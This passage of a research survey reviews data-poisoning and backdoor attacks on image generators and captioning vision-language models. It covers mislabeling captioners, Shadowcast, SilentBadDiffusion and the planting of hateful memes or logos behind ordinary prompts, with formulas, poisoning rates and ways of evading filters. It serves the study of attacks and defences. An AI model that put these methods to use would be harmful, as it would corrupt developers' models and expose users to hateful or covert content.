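The method, Hydra, first searches a list of rare words for triggers that move the source concept towards its target while disturbing other prompts as little as possible. It then trains the text encoder to keep the triggers apart from one another and from ordinary prompts. Finally, it trains the generator on ordinary pairs, poisoned pairs, and ordinary pairs with a trigger added to the caption but the picture unchanged. The last group teaches the model to ignore a trigger that appears in the wrong place.

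A generator can therefore store 500 false associations, so their number alone can't explain a collapse. Wang and colleagues attribute collapse to conflict, which arises when one word is tied to incompatible pictures or when the attention patterns of different concepts overlap. A trigger reduces the conflict because the word "sunglass" can keep its usual meaning when the trigger is absent. But having a trigger isn't enough. In tests with 50 concepts, random triggers and standard fine-tuning left the model accurate on 42% of ordinary prompts, as measured by CLIP. Carefully chosen triggers raised this to 82%, and adding Hydra's training raised it to 94%. Hydra's training with random triggers did worst, at 25%. Human raters gave higher scores but the same ranking.

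These results favour Ding and colleagues' explanation based on entangled concepts over their explanation based on limited capacity. A picture of a sandwich is a poor match for a caption about sunglasses whether or not a rare word comes first, so Hydra's poisoned pairs should also have a high AD, yet the model learned them. The comparison isn't exact, because Hydra retrains the text encoder, which Ding and colleagues kept fixed. Hydra's attackers also used 500 separate concept pairs, which removes some of the conflict in advance. People who only upload pictures can't add corrective training.

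Wang and colleagues also ran Nightshade in the same set-up. With 500 concepts poisoned, accuracy on ordinary LAION prompts fell to 57%, but the FID was 21.6, close to the clean model's and well below the 47.4 that Shan and colleagues had measured on SDXL. In this outside test, many images didn't match their prompts, but there was little sign of them degrading into noise. The two set-ups used different base models, and it is unclear how Wang and colleagues adapted an attack without triggers to a test built around them. Their baseline figures also need some caution, since the scores for another method, EvilEdit, are identical on all three datasets.

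### Could uncoordinated poisoners do this?

In the SDXL experiment, 250 people with 100 images each would have been enough, but only because the update was so small. Poisoning a model trained from scratch on 600 million pairs would take millions of images by either of two rough estimates. If the 5% poisoning rate that damaged the smaller model still applies, the poisoners would need about 29 million images. If each concept needs poison equal to 2% of its related clean images, as Shan and colleagues found for single attacks, 250 average concepts would take about 5 million. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, so 5 million images would be 20 per download. That is imaginable, but many people who download a tool never use it, and the developer's scraper would have to collect the images.

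If 250 people each picked one of 500 common nouns at random, they would cover about 197 different nouns. Real poisoners would be more likely to choose the same few words, such as popular art styles, so the poison would cover fewer concepts than in the experiments. If they chose different targets for the same word, their samples would partly cancel, and the word might lose its meaning without gaining a new one. Ding and colleagues didn't test this case because they gave each poisoned word a single target. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners coordinate. Disney, for example, might poison "Cinderella" alone and agree with other companies on "Mermaid". Coordination would strengthen the attack on each word, but it wouldn't spread the poison widely enough to break a whole model.

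A developer would almost certainly notice a collapse. Even 100 poisoned concepts nearly doubled SDXL's FID, and anyone who generated a few dozen images from a model with 500 poisoned concepts would see that something was wrong. Milder side effects can also reveal an attack. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) reports that poisoned models sometimes generated the attacker's target for prompts outside the attack.

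Further training on clean data only partly repairs the model. Ding and colleagues took the model in which 500 concepts had been poisoned with clean-label samples and trained it further on clean pairs. Its accuracy on all pictures rose from 57% to 70% after 10,000 pairs but only to 73% after 30,000, still far below the original 90%. They recommend going back to the last version from before the attack.

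A developer who is updating a finished model loses one round of training. Someone who trained from scratch on poisoned data has no earlier clean version to return to, and training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000. In both cases, training again on the same dataset would presumably fail in the same way until someone found the poison or replaced the data.

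## Do machine-written captions protect image generators?

Many developers now train image generators on captions written by a vision-language model instead of the text that came with each picture on the web. This step, called recaptioning, is used because web captions are often vague or inaccurate. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports that machine-written captions improved text-to-image models across the board. Wu and colleagues checked the documentation of 13 generators released between October 2022 and October 2024. Three, including SDXL and FLUX, disclosed nothing about their captions. Among the other ten, every model from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards used machine-written captions. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a new set of captions that improved Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT generator.

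Recaptioning should also stop dirty-label poison. If an attacker posts a cat photo captioned "a dog on the grass", the captioner describes a cat, and the developer discards the false caption along with any trigger phrase in it. Someone who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures behind existing captions gains little, because the captioner describes the new pictures.

This protection is only partial if the developer keeps some of the original captions. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), one reason to keep them in CLIP training is that machine-written captions are less varied than web text. A developer who kept half of the web captions would keep about half of the false ones.

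### Poison that already has the right caption

Nightshade alters pictures of dogs to teach a generator the features of a cat, but their captions are already correct. Shan and colleagues tested recaptioning by replacing all the captions in a poisoned dataset with new ones from BLIP, Salesforce's captioning model. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points, both for the model trained from scratch and for SDXL.

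The new captions usually still mentioned the poisoned concept or something related to it. Most captioners are built on models like CLIP, which learn to recognise what a picture shows, and an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. The perturbation targets the features a generator uses, which capture finer detail. Shan and colleagues conclude that the defence needs a captioner that writes the correct text for poisoned images. But a more accurate captioner wouldn't help, because "dog" is already the correct text. The captioner would have to write "cat", which means relying on the same features as the generator.

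The test used 300 poison samples per concept, three times as many as Nightshade needs in its best-known results, so it could have missed a moderate drop in each sample's effect. It also used only one captioner. A long caption that mentions a dog, a fence and a sunset might spread the poison's effect over several words, as happens with ordinary web captions.

### Making the captioner write the false caption

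Wu and colleagues turned the captioner into the source of the mismatch, in an attack they call adversarial mislabeling. Suppose the attacker wants a generator to draw statues when a user asks for a cat. The attacker takes a photo of a statue and alters it slightly so that the captioner describes a cat. The developer's own software then pairs the statue with a caption about a cat. To find the alteration δ, the attacker solves

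$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\ \phi(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\epsilon$$

where $x_r$ is the statue photo, $x_t$ is a photo of a cat, and φ is the captioner's image encoder. Dist measures how far apart the two sets of features are. The limit ε was 16/255, twice the limit in most of the encoder attacks described earlier.

The attacker needs the captioner's image encoder, but doesn't write any captions or need to know anything about the generator. The encoder is often available. Except for OpenAI and Google, every developer in the survey who documented recaptioning since 2023 used a public captioner.

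The experiments tested three public captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, on two sets of pictures. An attempt succeeded only if the caption named the false concept, left out the real one and fitted the cat photo better than the statue photo. The captioners mislabelled 71% to 73% of the altered pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 89% to 93% of those from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs. Wu and colleagues suggest that LAION's plainer pictures, many with empty backgrounds, leave less room to hide the changes. Asking CogVLM for a very short or very detailed caption made little difference.

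### How many mislabelled pictures a generator needs

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX on the resulting pairs, poisoning 25 concepts at once. A CLIP classifier sorted the generated pictures into 100 concepts, and the success rate was the share it assigned to a concept other than the one in the prompt. A picture could count as a success without showing the attacker's substitute, although pictures often did. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 9% on this measure.

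For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack's success rate rose to 58% with 25 poison samples per concept, 82% with 50 and 95% with 125. These counts include only pictures that the captioner mislabelled. An attacker who uses the same public captioner can check whether it mislabels a picture before posting it.

The fine-tuning sets had only 12,500 pairs, so 125 poison samples for each of 25 concepts made up a quarter of the data. If the clean pairs were spread evenly over the 100 concepts, each concept would have about 94 of them, fewer than the poison samples. Ding and colleagues also found that poisoning many concepts can damage a generator in general, which this measure would count as success. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 model trained from scratch is better evidence. Its training set had about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poison samples per concept, or 2.5% of the data in total, and the attack succeeded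 97% of the time.

The paper also claims that mislabelled pictures are more potent than ordinary pictures with false captions, and suggests this is because the altered pictures produce a larger training loss and so change the model more. The difference was 95% against 85% in one comparison on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 94% against 93% on SDXL, and it reversed slightly on FLUX (99% against 100%). The attack's main advantage is that it gets false captions past recaptioning.

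### Defences and an attacker who expects them

A developer can alter each picture before captioning it, then pair the caption with the original picture. The next table shows how well three such alterations worked against the basic attack and against an attacker who prepared for them. The tests used CogVLM, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the four concept pairs that were easiest to mislabel.

| Change before captioning | Pictures mislabelled, basic attack | Pictures mislabelled, prepared attacker | Generator success, basic attack | Generator success, prepared attacker |
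|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression, which takes almost no compute, completely stopped the basic attack. The developer can also filter the finished pairs. Removing those with the lowest CLIP similarity caught every poison sample, but also removed 5% of the clean pairs. Filters for poor image quality and poor captions caught 6% and 1% of the poison samples, respectively, while a filter for high training loss caught 45%.

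The prepared attacker builds both of the strong defences into the optimisation:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\phi(\text{JPEG}(x_r+\delta)),\ \phi(x_t)\big)-\alpha\,\text{sim}(x_r+\delta,\ C_t)$$

JPEG is a differentiable version of the compression, and sim is the CLIP similarity between the altered picture and $C_t$, the caption of the cat photo. α sets the weight of the second term. With these changes, the similarity filter caught only 6% of the poison samples. This result is a worst case, because the attacker knows exactly which defences the developer uses and their settings.

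Using several captioners gives only limited protection. Nvidia's SANA captions each picture with several models and picks one caption at random, favouring those with higher CLIP similarity. Wu and colleagues imitated this with their three captioners. When they always chose the caption with the highest CLIP similarity, 99% of the altered pictures were mislabelled, because the attacker had raised the false caption's similarity. Choosing more randomly cut this to 38%, but the generator still failed on 60% of its pictures for the poisoned concepts.

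The most effective defence was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it along with the attacker's changes. It cut the mislabelling caused by the prepared attacker to 1.7%. It also blurred away real content, so the captions fitted the original pictures less well, and more than a quarter of the dataset fell below the caption-picture similarity that developers usually require. A generator fine-tuned on these captions, with no poison in the data, drew a seaside scene without the two birds in its prompt. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics card, so 100 million would take about 140 years. The purifier was a 2022 model trained on ImageNet, and a newer one might do less damage.

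### Captioners that attackers can't download

The basic attack fooled captioners other than its target less than 1% of the time. To improve this, Wu and colleagues optimised each picture against eight public image encoders at once. The new version fooled LLaVA on 73% of pictures and BLIP-3 on 81%, but CogVLM on only 19%, probably because CogVLM's encoder differs more from those eight.

The attack also worked on two commercial services. Microsoft's captioner mislabelled 42% of pictures and Google's mislabelled 45%. After fine-tuning on pictures that a service had mislabelled, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the poisoned concept 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. Both figures come from the same four concept pairs as the defence tests. The "over 73%" success against these services reported in the paper's abstract refers to these generator failures, not to the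 captioning errors.

Anyone can pay to use these services, so an attacker can test pictures and discard the failures before posting. At the prices and the five queries per picture that Wu and colleagues report, finding 125 mislabelled pictures would cost about $1 with Microsoft and $2 with Google. Such a small number of queries is hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Microsoft told the researchers that the work had no security impact.

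This attack also withstood the similarity filter, which removed only 13% of its poison samples. But four of the eight encoders were OpenAI's CLIP models, and the filter also uses CLIP, so the attacker may have optimised against a model very similar to the filter's. A filter built on an unrelated encoder would be a fairer test. A developer with a private captioner is better protected, because the attacker can't check which pictures it mislabels. OpenAI and Google both used their own captioners, and an attack that works on Google's public service may not work on the captioner Google used for its generators.

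Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, found one pattern that works on any picture. It changes 7 of the 577 patches that BLIP receives and makes BLIP write a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. Parekh had full access to BLIP's weights and did not train a generator, but an attacker could apply such a pattern to thousands of pictures without optimising a new one for each.

### Poisoning the captioner's own training

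Captioning errors affect generators even without an attacker. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, found that differences in caption quality persistently affected what generators produced after fine-tuning. An attacker who could make a captioner consistently wrong about one subject could therefore influence every generator trained on its captions.

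Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, showed how to do this to a vision-language model with clean-label poison. In one test, they wanted the model to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. They collected photos of Biden, had a vision-language model caption them, and had a language model rewrite each caption so that it clearly mentioned Biden. They then altered each photo to bring its features close to those of a Trump photo:

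$$\min_{x_p}\ \lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $x_d$ is the original Biden photo, $x_p$ is its altered copy, $x_o$ is a photo of Trump, F is the model's image encoder, and ε is 8/255. A person looking at the altered copy sees Biden with a caption about Biden. The encoder's weights stay fixed during fine-tuning, so the rest of the model learns to output "Biden" when it receives Trump-like features. The attack needs no trigger because real photos of Trump already have those features.

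Xu and colleagues added these pairs to 3,500 clean ones and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5. With 30 poison samples, the model gave the wrong name for over 60% of new photos, and with 50, for over 95%. In a second task, 50 samples made it mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light 80% of the time. Accuracy on two standard benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers also taught the model to describe junk food as healthy. If a model poisoned this way captioned a generator's training images, the generator could learn to draw burgers for "healthy food". Poison made with a different vision-language model was weaker but generally still worked. The attack survived JPEG compression in three of four tasks.

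*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) separately tests Shadowcast on BLIP-2, a captioning model, and reports success rates of 83% to 84% on three datasets with only a small loss in caption quality. This is evidence that the attack works on captioners as well as on models that answer questions.

A poisoned captioner would give an attacker far more influence over an image generator than poisoned pictures do. If the captioner misnames a subject every time, it also mislabels the clean pictures that would otherwise dilute the poison, so adding more of them no longer helps. But the attacker has to get the 50 samples into the captioner's fine-tuning data, where they made up 1.4% of the total, and developers choose such data more carefully than data scraped from the web. Xu and colleagues didn't train a generator on the poisoned model's captions, so the size of the effect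 is unknown.

Backdoors let an attacker control the captions of selected pictures. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, added noise to the objects in 30% of an older captioner's training pictures and replaced their captions with "you are under attack". The captioner then wrote this sentence, or something close to it, for 95% to 98% of new pictures with the noise. Few attackers could control 30% of a captioner's data. According to *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), most backdoor attacks on vision-language models assume the attacker can access the model's internals or change its training objective, though the paper's own attack uses only data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, uses poisoning rates of up to 5%.

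The newest backdoor designs would suit an attack on recaptioning better. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the caption after training, by hiding the caption in the picture as a faint pattern. The attacker could then post pictures with any false captions hidden in them, without poisoning the captioner again. For a captioner with public weights, though, adversarial mislabeling already achieves much the same without access to its training. A backdoor would be most useful against a private captioner, but that captioner's training data is also the hardest for an outsider to reach.

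## Can poisoning make a generator produce copyrighted, unsafe or promotional images?

The attacks on generators described so far replace one ordinary subject with another, such as dogs with cats. Some attackers would care more about getting a particular kind of image. A copyright owner might want a close copy of a protected picture to use in court, an extremist might want hateful images to reach particular users, and a company might want free advertising. Researchers have demonstrated all three kinds of attack, mostly by fine-tuning an existing generator on a small, heavily poisoned dataset.

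### Rebuilding a protected picture from its parts

Putting many copies of a picture into the training data can make a generator reproduce it, but a developer who screens for protected works could remove the copies. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that gets around such screening. The attacker owns the copyright to a picture and plans to sue the company that trained the model.

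The attacker's software splits the target picture into its main visible elements, usually four or five, and writes a short phrase for each. For a cartoon character, the elements might be its eyes, its tail and the markings on its body. An image generator then paints a new, otherwise unrelated scene around each element, and a language model writes a matching caption that includes the phrase. Fine-tuning on these poison samples links each phrase to its element. When the attacker later enters a prompt that lists all the phrases, the model combines the elements, and the result can closely resemble the target picture, even though the training data never contained it whole.

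The attack has to meet two conditions:

$$F\big(M(y^t),\,x^t\big) > \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x\in\mathcal{P}} F(x,\,x^t) < \tau$$

Here $x^t$ is the protected picture, $y^t$ the prompt that lists its elements, M the fine-tuned model, $\mathcal{P}$ the poison set and F a measure of how similar two pictures are. The model's output must closely resemble the protected picture, but no poison sample may. Wang and colleagues calculated F with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, and counted a generated picture as a copy if it scored above 0.5.

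That cutoff is debatable. The paper tests it on a photograph and a generated image from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, and the pair scored 0.47. The paper presents this as support for the cutoff, but the score is below it, so the pair would not count as a copy under the paper's own rule. The poison samples were also not far below the cutoff, since the closest one to each protected picture scored about 0.44 on average.

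For the main tests, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked 20 pictures in each of two settings. With Pokémon characters as both the protected pictures and the clean data, 9% of the images from the listing prompt were copies at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 37% were copies at 15%. With Midjourney pictures as the protected pictures and 3,000 LAION pictures as the clean data, the figures were 17% and 55%. Ordinary prompts still gave normal images. On average, the first copy appeared only after 32 to 61 passes over the data, so a developer who trained for fewer passes might see no copies.

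These poisoning rates are very high for scraped data, so Wang and colleagues also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately, using clean images from another web dataset. The next table lists the results of both experiments in order of poisoning rate.

| Poison samples (average) | Clean pictures | Poisoning rate | Copies among images from the listing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
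| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

The attack's success follows the poisoning rate much more closely than the number of poison samples. 36 samples among 10,000 clean pictures worked almost as well as 118 among 30,000. Clean data probably dilutes this attack because the phrases are made of ordinary words, and the model keeps learning other meanings for those words from clean pictures. The rate isn't the only factor, however, since a rate of 5% in the LAION setting produced fewer copies than 2.34% did here.

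The 0.20% poisoning rate that Wang and colleagues highlight in their abstract produced only about one copy per 100 images. An ordinary user would almost never see a copy, even with the right prompt. But a copyright owner who wants evidence can keep generating images until a copy appears, so a 1% success rate could still be enough.

The attacker also has to control the captions, and buying expired domains doesn't provide that control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changing captions is harder than swapping pictures. Machine-written captions could also be an obstacle, because they would probably mention the planted element, which is plainly visible, but might not use the attacker's phrase for it.

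### Why a stronger generator can be easier to attack

SilentBadDiffusion relies on a generator's ability to follow a prompt that describes several things at once, an ability developers try to improve. A weak generator may draw only two of five listed elements, while a stronger one draws all five in a sensible arrangement. Wang and colleagues therefore expected better models to be easier to attack and tested five versions of Stable Diffusion at a poisoning rate of 10%.

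| Stable Diffusion version | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 18.14% |
| 1.2 | 13.43% | 32.52% |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 44.62% |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 47.61% |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 45.47% |

The copying rate rose from version 1.1 to version 1.4, each trained further from an earlier version. Version 1.5 did slightly worse than 1.4, as it also did in an outside evaluation. The large increase came between 1.1 and 1.3. With 20 protected pictures per setting, the differences among 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 are too small to mean much.

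The argument makes sense, but this is a narrow test of it because all five versions have the same design and differ mainly in how long they trained. A newer generator may combine elements better and also have a different autoencoder, text encoder and training data, any of which could make the attack easier or harder.

### Training pictures that hide the work

A copyright owner who used SilentBadDiffusion would find it awkward to prove infringement in court. *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a copyright claim in the United States requires showing that the accused had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Claimants usually show access by finding the work in the training data. In a case that artists brought against Stability AI, for example, a public search tool found their pictures in LAION-5B,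 which Lu and colleagues say allowed the case to go ahead. SilentBadDiffusion puts only pieces of the work in the training data, and pointing to them could reveal who put them there.

Lu and colleagues show that even a complete work can be in the training data without anyone being able to see it. As with Nightshade's altered pictures, an image that looks harmless can have nearly the same latent as a very different one, here the protected work. To make such a disguise $x_d$, they start from an unrelated picture $x_b$ and solve

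$$\min_{x_d}\ \alpha\,D_1(x_b,\,x_d) + D_2\big(\mathcal{E}(x_c),\,\mathcal{E}(x_d)\big)$$

where $x_c$ is the protected picture and $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder half of the autoencoder. The first term keeps the disguise looking like the unrelated picture, and the second moves its latent towards that of the protected one. Unlike Nightshade, the method aims to make the model learn a particular picture, so it doesn't depend on captions.

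The weight α has to balance the two terms. If it is too small, the protected work remains visible in the disguise. If it is too large, the latent doesn't move far enough and the model learns nothing about the work.

Researchers hid a letter "A" in photos of a water bottle, Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in sketches of a house, and the style of *The Starry Night* in watercolours. They then used textual inversion, a method that keeps the generator's weights fixed and learns a new "word" from a few example pictures. Using a word learned from three or four of the disguised images, the generator drew the hidden letter, sunflowers or style. The researchers judged the results by eye and did not measure how often this worked.

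Hiding a small symbol was easy, but hiding a whole painting was harder. The house sketches had to be placed on a blurred copy of the painting, which kept its colours, and the method failed on a white background. Flipping a disguise could also remove its effect, but Lu and colleagues fixed this by including flipped copies in the optimisation.

In most of these tests, the model trained only on disguises. One test instead took a model that already generated faces and trained it further on 1,000 clean face photos and 100 disguises (five pictures, each repeated 20 times). The hidden symbol appeared in 3 of 20 generated faces. This is modest evidence, since disguises made up 9% of the data and removing duplicates would have left only five of them.

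### What counts as access

Lu and colleagues propose "acknowledgment", a broader concept than access. A training picture would acknowledge a protected work if its latent is similar enough to the work's, whatever the picture looks like. The concept would matter when a developer produces a near-copy of a work and claims that the model generated it independently. They don't expect it to change decisions about fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

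An auditor could find disguises by comparing the latent of the protected work with that of every training picture, then running any close match through the whole autoencoder. The decoder turns the latent back into a picture, which reveals the hidden work. In small tests where the protected work was available, comparing latents found every disguise with no false alarms.

Detecting disguises was less reliable without a particular copyrighted work to check for. Disguised images tend to change when the autoencoder encodes and decodes them, so a large change is suspicious. But a cutoff low enough to catch every disguised symbol also flagged 42 of 100 ordinary photographs, while the equivalent cutoffs flagged two for the sunflowers and none for the style. Lu and colleagues tried to make symbol disguises that kept their appearance after decoding, but these no longer taught the model the symbol.

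Acknowledgment would be difficult to apply as a legal test. Whether a picture counts would depend on the developer's autoencoder, so the same file could acknowledge a work for one generator and not for another. The test also wouldn't clearly cover SilentBadDiffusion, because each poison sample contains only one element of a work. Lu and colleagues mention splitting a work across several disguises as a possibility for future research. A developer who collected disguises by accident would also count as having acknowledged works that nobody at the company could have seen. The definition could help establish where a near-copy came from, but not who should be responsible for it.

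### Hateful pictures from ordinary prompts

*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* describes an attacker who wants a model to produce hateful images in response to a harmless prompt, such as a request for a cat. The attacker picks a prompt that the intended victims are likely to use. The attacker also controls the fine-tuning, either as a contractor who trains the model for someone else or as someone who publishes a modified version for download.

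The researchers collected variants of four hateful memes, including Pepe the Frog and an antisemitic caricature, and paired each picture with a caption such as "a photo of a cat". They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5 to 50 of these pairs for 40 passes, with no clean pictures. With 20 pairs, prompting for a cat produced pictures that closely resembled the meme in all four cases.

They measured resemblance as the average similarity between the generated pictures and the meme, using the image encoder of the captioning model BLIP. With only five pairs, the score was 77% for the caricature but 53% for Pepe. A clean model's pictures of cats and trucks scored 60% against each other, so a score in the fifties is weak evidence that an attack worked.

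Memes are hard for safety filters to classify because their meaning depends on context. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter treats Pepe as safe. Another classifier detects unsafe images in general with over 90% accuracy, but its accuracy on hateful memes was only 44%. The attack also worked with nudity, which filters are better at detecting.

### How the damage spreads and how the attacker hides it

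The attack on "cat" also changed what the model drew for "dog", "airplane" and "truck". Nightshade similarly damages related words, but this attack reached concepts that people would consider unrelated. It also made ordinary pictures worse, with twenty caricature pairs raising the FID from 40.4 to 91.9 (lower is better). These side effects make the tampering easy to notice, which is a problem for an attacker who hopes that someone will adopt the model.

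To explain them, the researchers measured how similar two concepts are to the generator itself. They had the clean model draw 100 pictures for each prompt and averaged the similarity over all pairs:

$$S(p_q,\,p_t) = \frac{1}{|I_q|\,|I_t|}\sum_{i\in I_q}\sum_{j\in I_t}\text{sim}\big(E(i),\,E(j)\big)$$

$I_t$ and $I_q$ are the pictures for the attacked prompt $p_t$ and another prompt $p_q$, and E is the BLIP image encoder. After poisoning, concepts more similar to the attacked one by this measure produced pictures that looked more like the meme. Trucks had a similarity of 60% to cats, which may be why their pictures changed too. The pattern held for each meme and for attacks on both "cat" and "dog", but there were only three other concepts to compare for each attack, so the evidence is suggestive rather than precise.

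The remedy helps the attacker because it repairs other concepts but leaves the poisoned one in place. After a single correctly captioned picture of a dog was added to the 20 poison samples, the model drew normal dogs, airplanes and trucks again but still drew cats as the caricature. The FID for the caricature fell from 91.9 to 49.4. The choice of concept matters because the correction spreads in the same way as the damage. When ten pictures of a cartoon car, which is less similar to a cat, were added instead, the prompt for a dog still produced the caricature.

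One clean picture could undo so much partly because the fine-tuning set contained no other pictures that taught the model about dogs, and the model saw this one 40 times. In a dataset with thousands of clean pictures, much of the spread might never appear. Some would probably remain, since Nightshade's damage spread even though its training data included clean images.

The attacker can also reduce side effects by choosing a prompt that already describes the unwanted picture, because fewer samples are then needed and the rest of the model changes less. With five samples, linking Pepe to "cartoon frog" gave a similarity of 85%, compared with 49% for "dog". However, this approach limits which prompts the attacker can use.

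Further training on unrelated data didn't remove the attack. After fine-tuning on ten pictures of a cartoon car, the model still produced pictures with over 75% similarity to the caricature when asked for a cat. The recommended defenses are checking generated pictures against known memes and retraining on correct pictures for any prompt that users report, though retraining can only happen after someone has seen the hateful picture.

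An attacker who could only add data would face more obstacles, because ordinary cat pictures would dilute the poison and recaptioning would replace "a photo of a cat" with a description of the meme.

### Logos without a trigger phrase

The *Silent Branding Attack* makes a generator add a logo to images without any special word in the prompt, by repeating the logo in training pictures whose captions never mention it. Advertising doesn't need to replace anything in the image. If a logo appears on a backpack, the user still gets the backpack and may not mind or notice the logo.

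Repetition is enough because a generator learns which pictures go with a caption, including details that the caption leaves out. Suppose that a fraction r of the training pictures contains a logo, regardless of subject. During training, the network predicts noise more accurately if it learns how often the logo appears. A model that matched its data perfectly would draw the logo in a fraction r of its own pictures, whatever the prompt. In one demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of the same toy in different places and styles, with captions that didn't mention it. The toy then appeared in all the pictures they generated for prompts such as a campfire scene.

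The same reasoning suggests that recaptioning would weaken the attack. If a captioner mentioned the logo each time, the model could associate the logo with those words and would be less likely to draw it for prompts without them. The researchers kept the original captions, so they didn't test this.

The attacker starts with a high-quality dataset and uses software that finds places in each picture where a logo would look natural and paints it in to match the style. The attacker then uploads the dataset to a sharing site, and other people download it to fine-tune their own models. The experiments used SDXL and two datasets, one of varied Midjourney pictures and one of tarot cards. A detector counted how many of the generated pictures contained the logo, and the results were averaged over eight made-up logos.

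| Poisoning rate | Logo in pictures, Midjourney data | Logo in pictures, tarot data |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The logo always appeared less often in generated images than in the training data, at roughly 40% to 57% of the poisoning rate. Evidently the model learned the pattern imperfectly or the detector missed some logos. Either way, the attack doesn't amplify the poison. If the same proportion held at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the logo would appear in about one picture in 2,000, which would be worth little to an advertiser unless the model became very popular.

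An attacker can concentrate the effect on prompts with a particular phrase or subject. When the attacker put "high quality, 4K" in the captions of the poisoned pictures, a 5% poisoning rate made the logo appear in 45.5% of the pictures generated from prompts with that phrase. Putting the logo only on backpacks gave 48.5% at the same rate. At a 1% rate, the figures were 6.5% and 8.5%. Many users routinely add phrases like "high quality, 4K" to their prompts, so the phrase version could still reach a lot of people.

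People who saw the poisoned images one at a time rejected few of them, though they easily noticed pasted-in logos. GPT-4o flagged poisoned images only slightly more often than it wrongly flagged originals. But when the researchers gave it several images at once and asked about the whole set, it noticed the repeated logo. A developer therefore needs to look for patterns across a dataset, which takes more computation than checking each image separately. The attack can't easily avoid this kind of check because it relies on repeating the logo.

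When the researchers fine-tuned another model on pictures from a poisoned one, the new model also drew the logo. Newer generators weren't consistently easier to poison than older ones. On the Midjourney data, the logo appeared in 27.6% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45.0% from SDXL and 23.9% from FLUX. The researchers warn against comparing these rates directly because the models differ in design and resolution. Still, the results don't support extending Wang and colleagues' finding about stronger models to an attack that doesn't depend on combining several elements.

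### Logos that appear only after editing

People often generate a picture with one model and edit it with another. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, found that the editing model can make an invisible logo in the picture visible. They changed the colour values in the shape of a logo by 2 steps out of 255, then asked commercial editing models to add an object. When the picture contained a faint Mercedes-Benz logo and the user asked for a car, the models sometimes added a Mercedes.

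This works best on plain backgrounds and when the request fits the brand. In one test, the hidden Mercedes logo appeared on 45% of cars but only 4% of bags. The rest of the picture interferes with the faint signal, and the editing model seems to use the signal only when it helps decide what to draw.

Sun and colleagues tested two attackers. The first runs an image generation service and hides a logo in each picture before returning it. This attack succeeded in 44.4% of edits on average, compared with 2.7% for pictures without a hidden logo. The second publishes a generator whose weights already produce the hidden logo, and this attack succeeded in 32.2% of edits. The paper calls the second attack poisoning, but the attacker fine-tunes the model directly, so the result isn't evidence that adding pictures to a dataset would have the same effect.

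With ordinary fine-tuning, the model either ignored the faint logo or drew it openly, so Sun and colleagues had to train it first on plain layouts, then on a visible logo, and then gradually fade the logo out. An attacker who only supplied data couldn't schedule training this way. The researchers also measured success rates on editing requests they had selected to suit each logo, so the rates would be lower for requests in general. Redrawing the background before editing stopped 92.3% of the attacks from the published model.

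### Models that write and draw

Some newer models use a single transformer to generate both text and pictures, one small unit, or token, at a time. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, showed that in such models a poisoned picture can lead to poisoned text. A harmless word in the user's request, such as "cool", makes the model draw a picture with a brand's logo. The model then continues from its own picture and writes a message promoting the brand, and the matching picture and text may be more convincing together than either alone.

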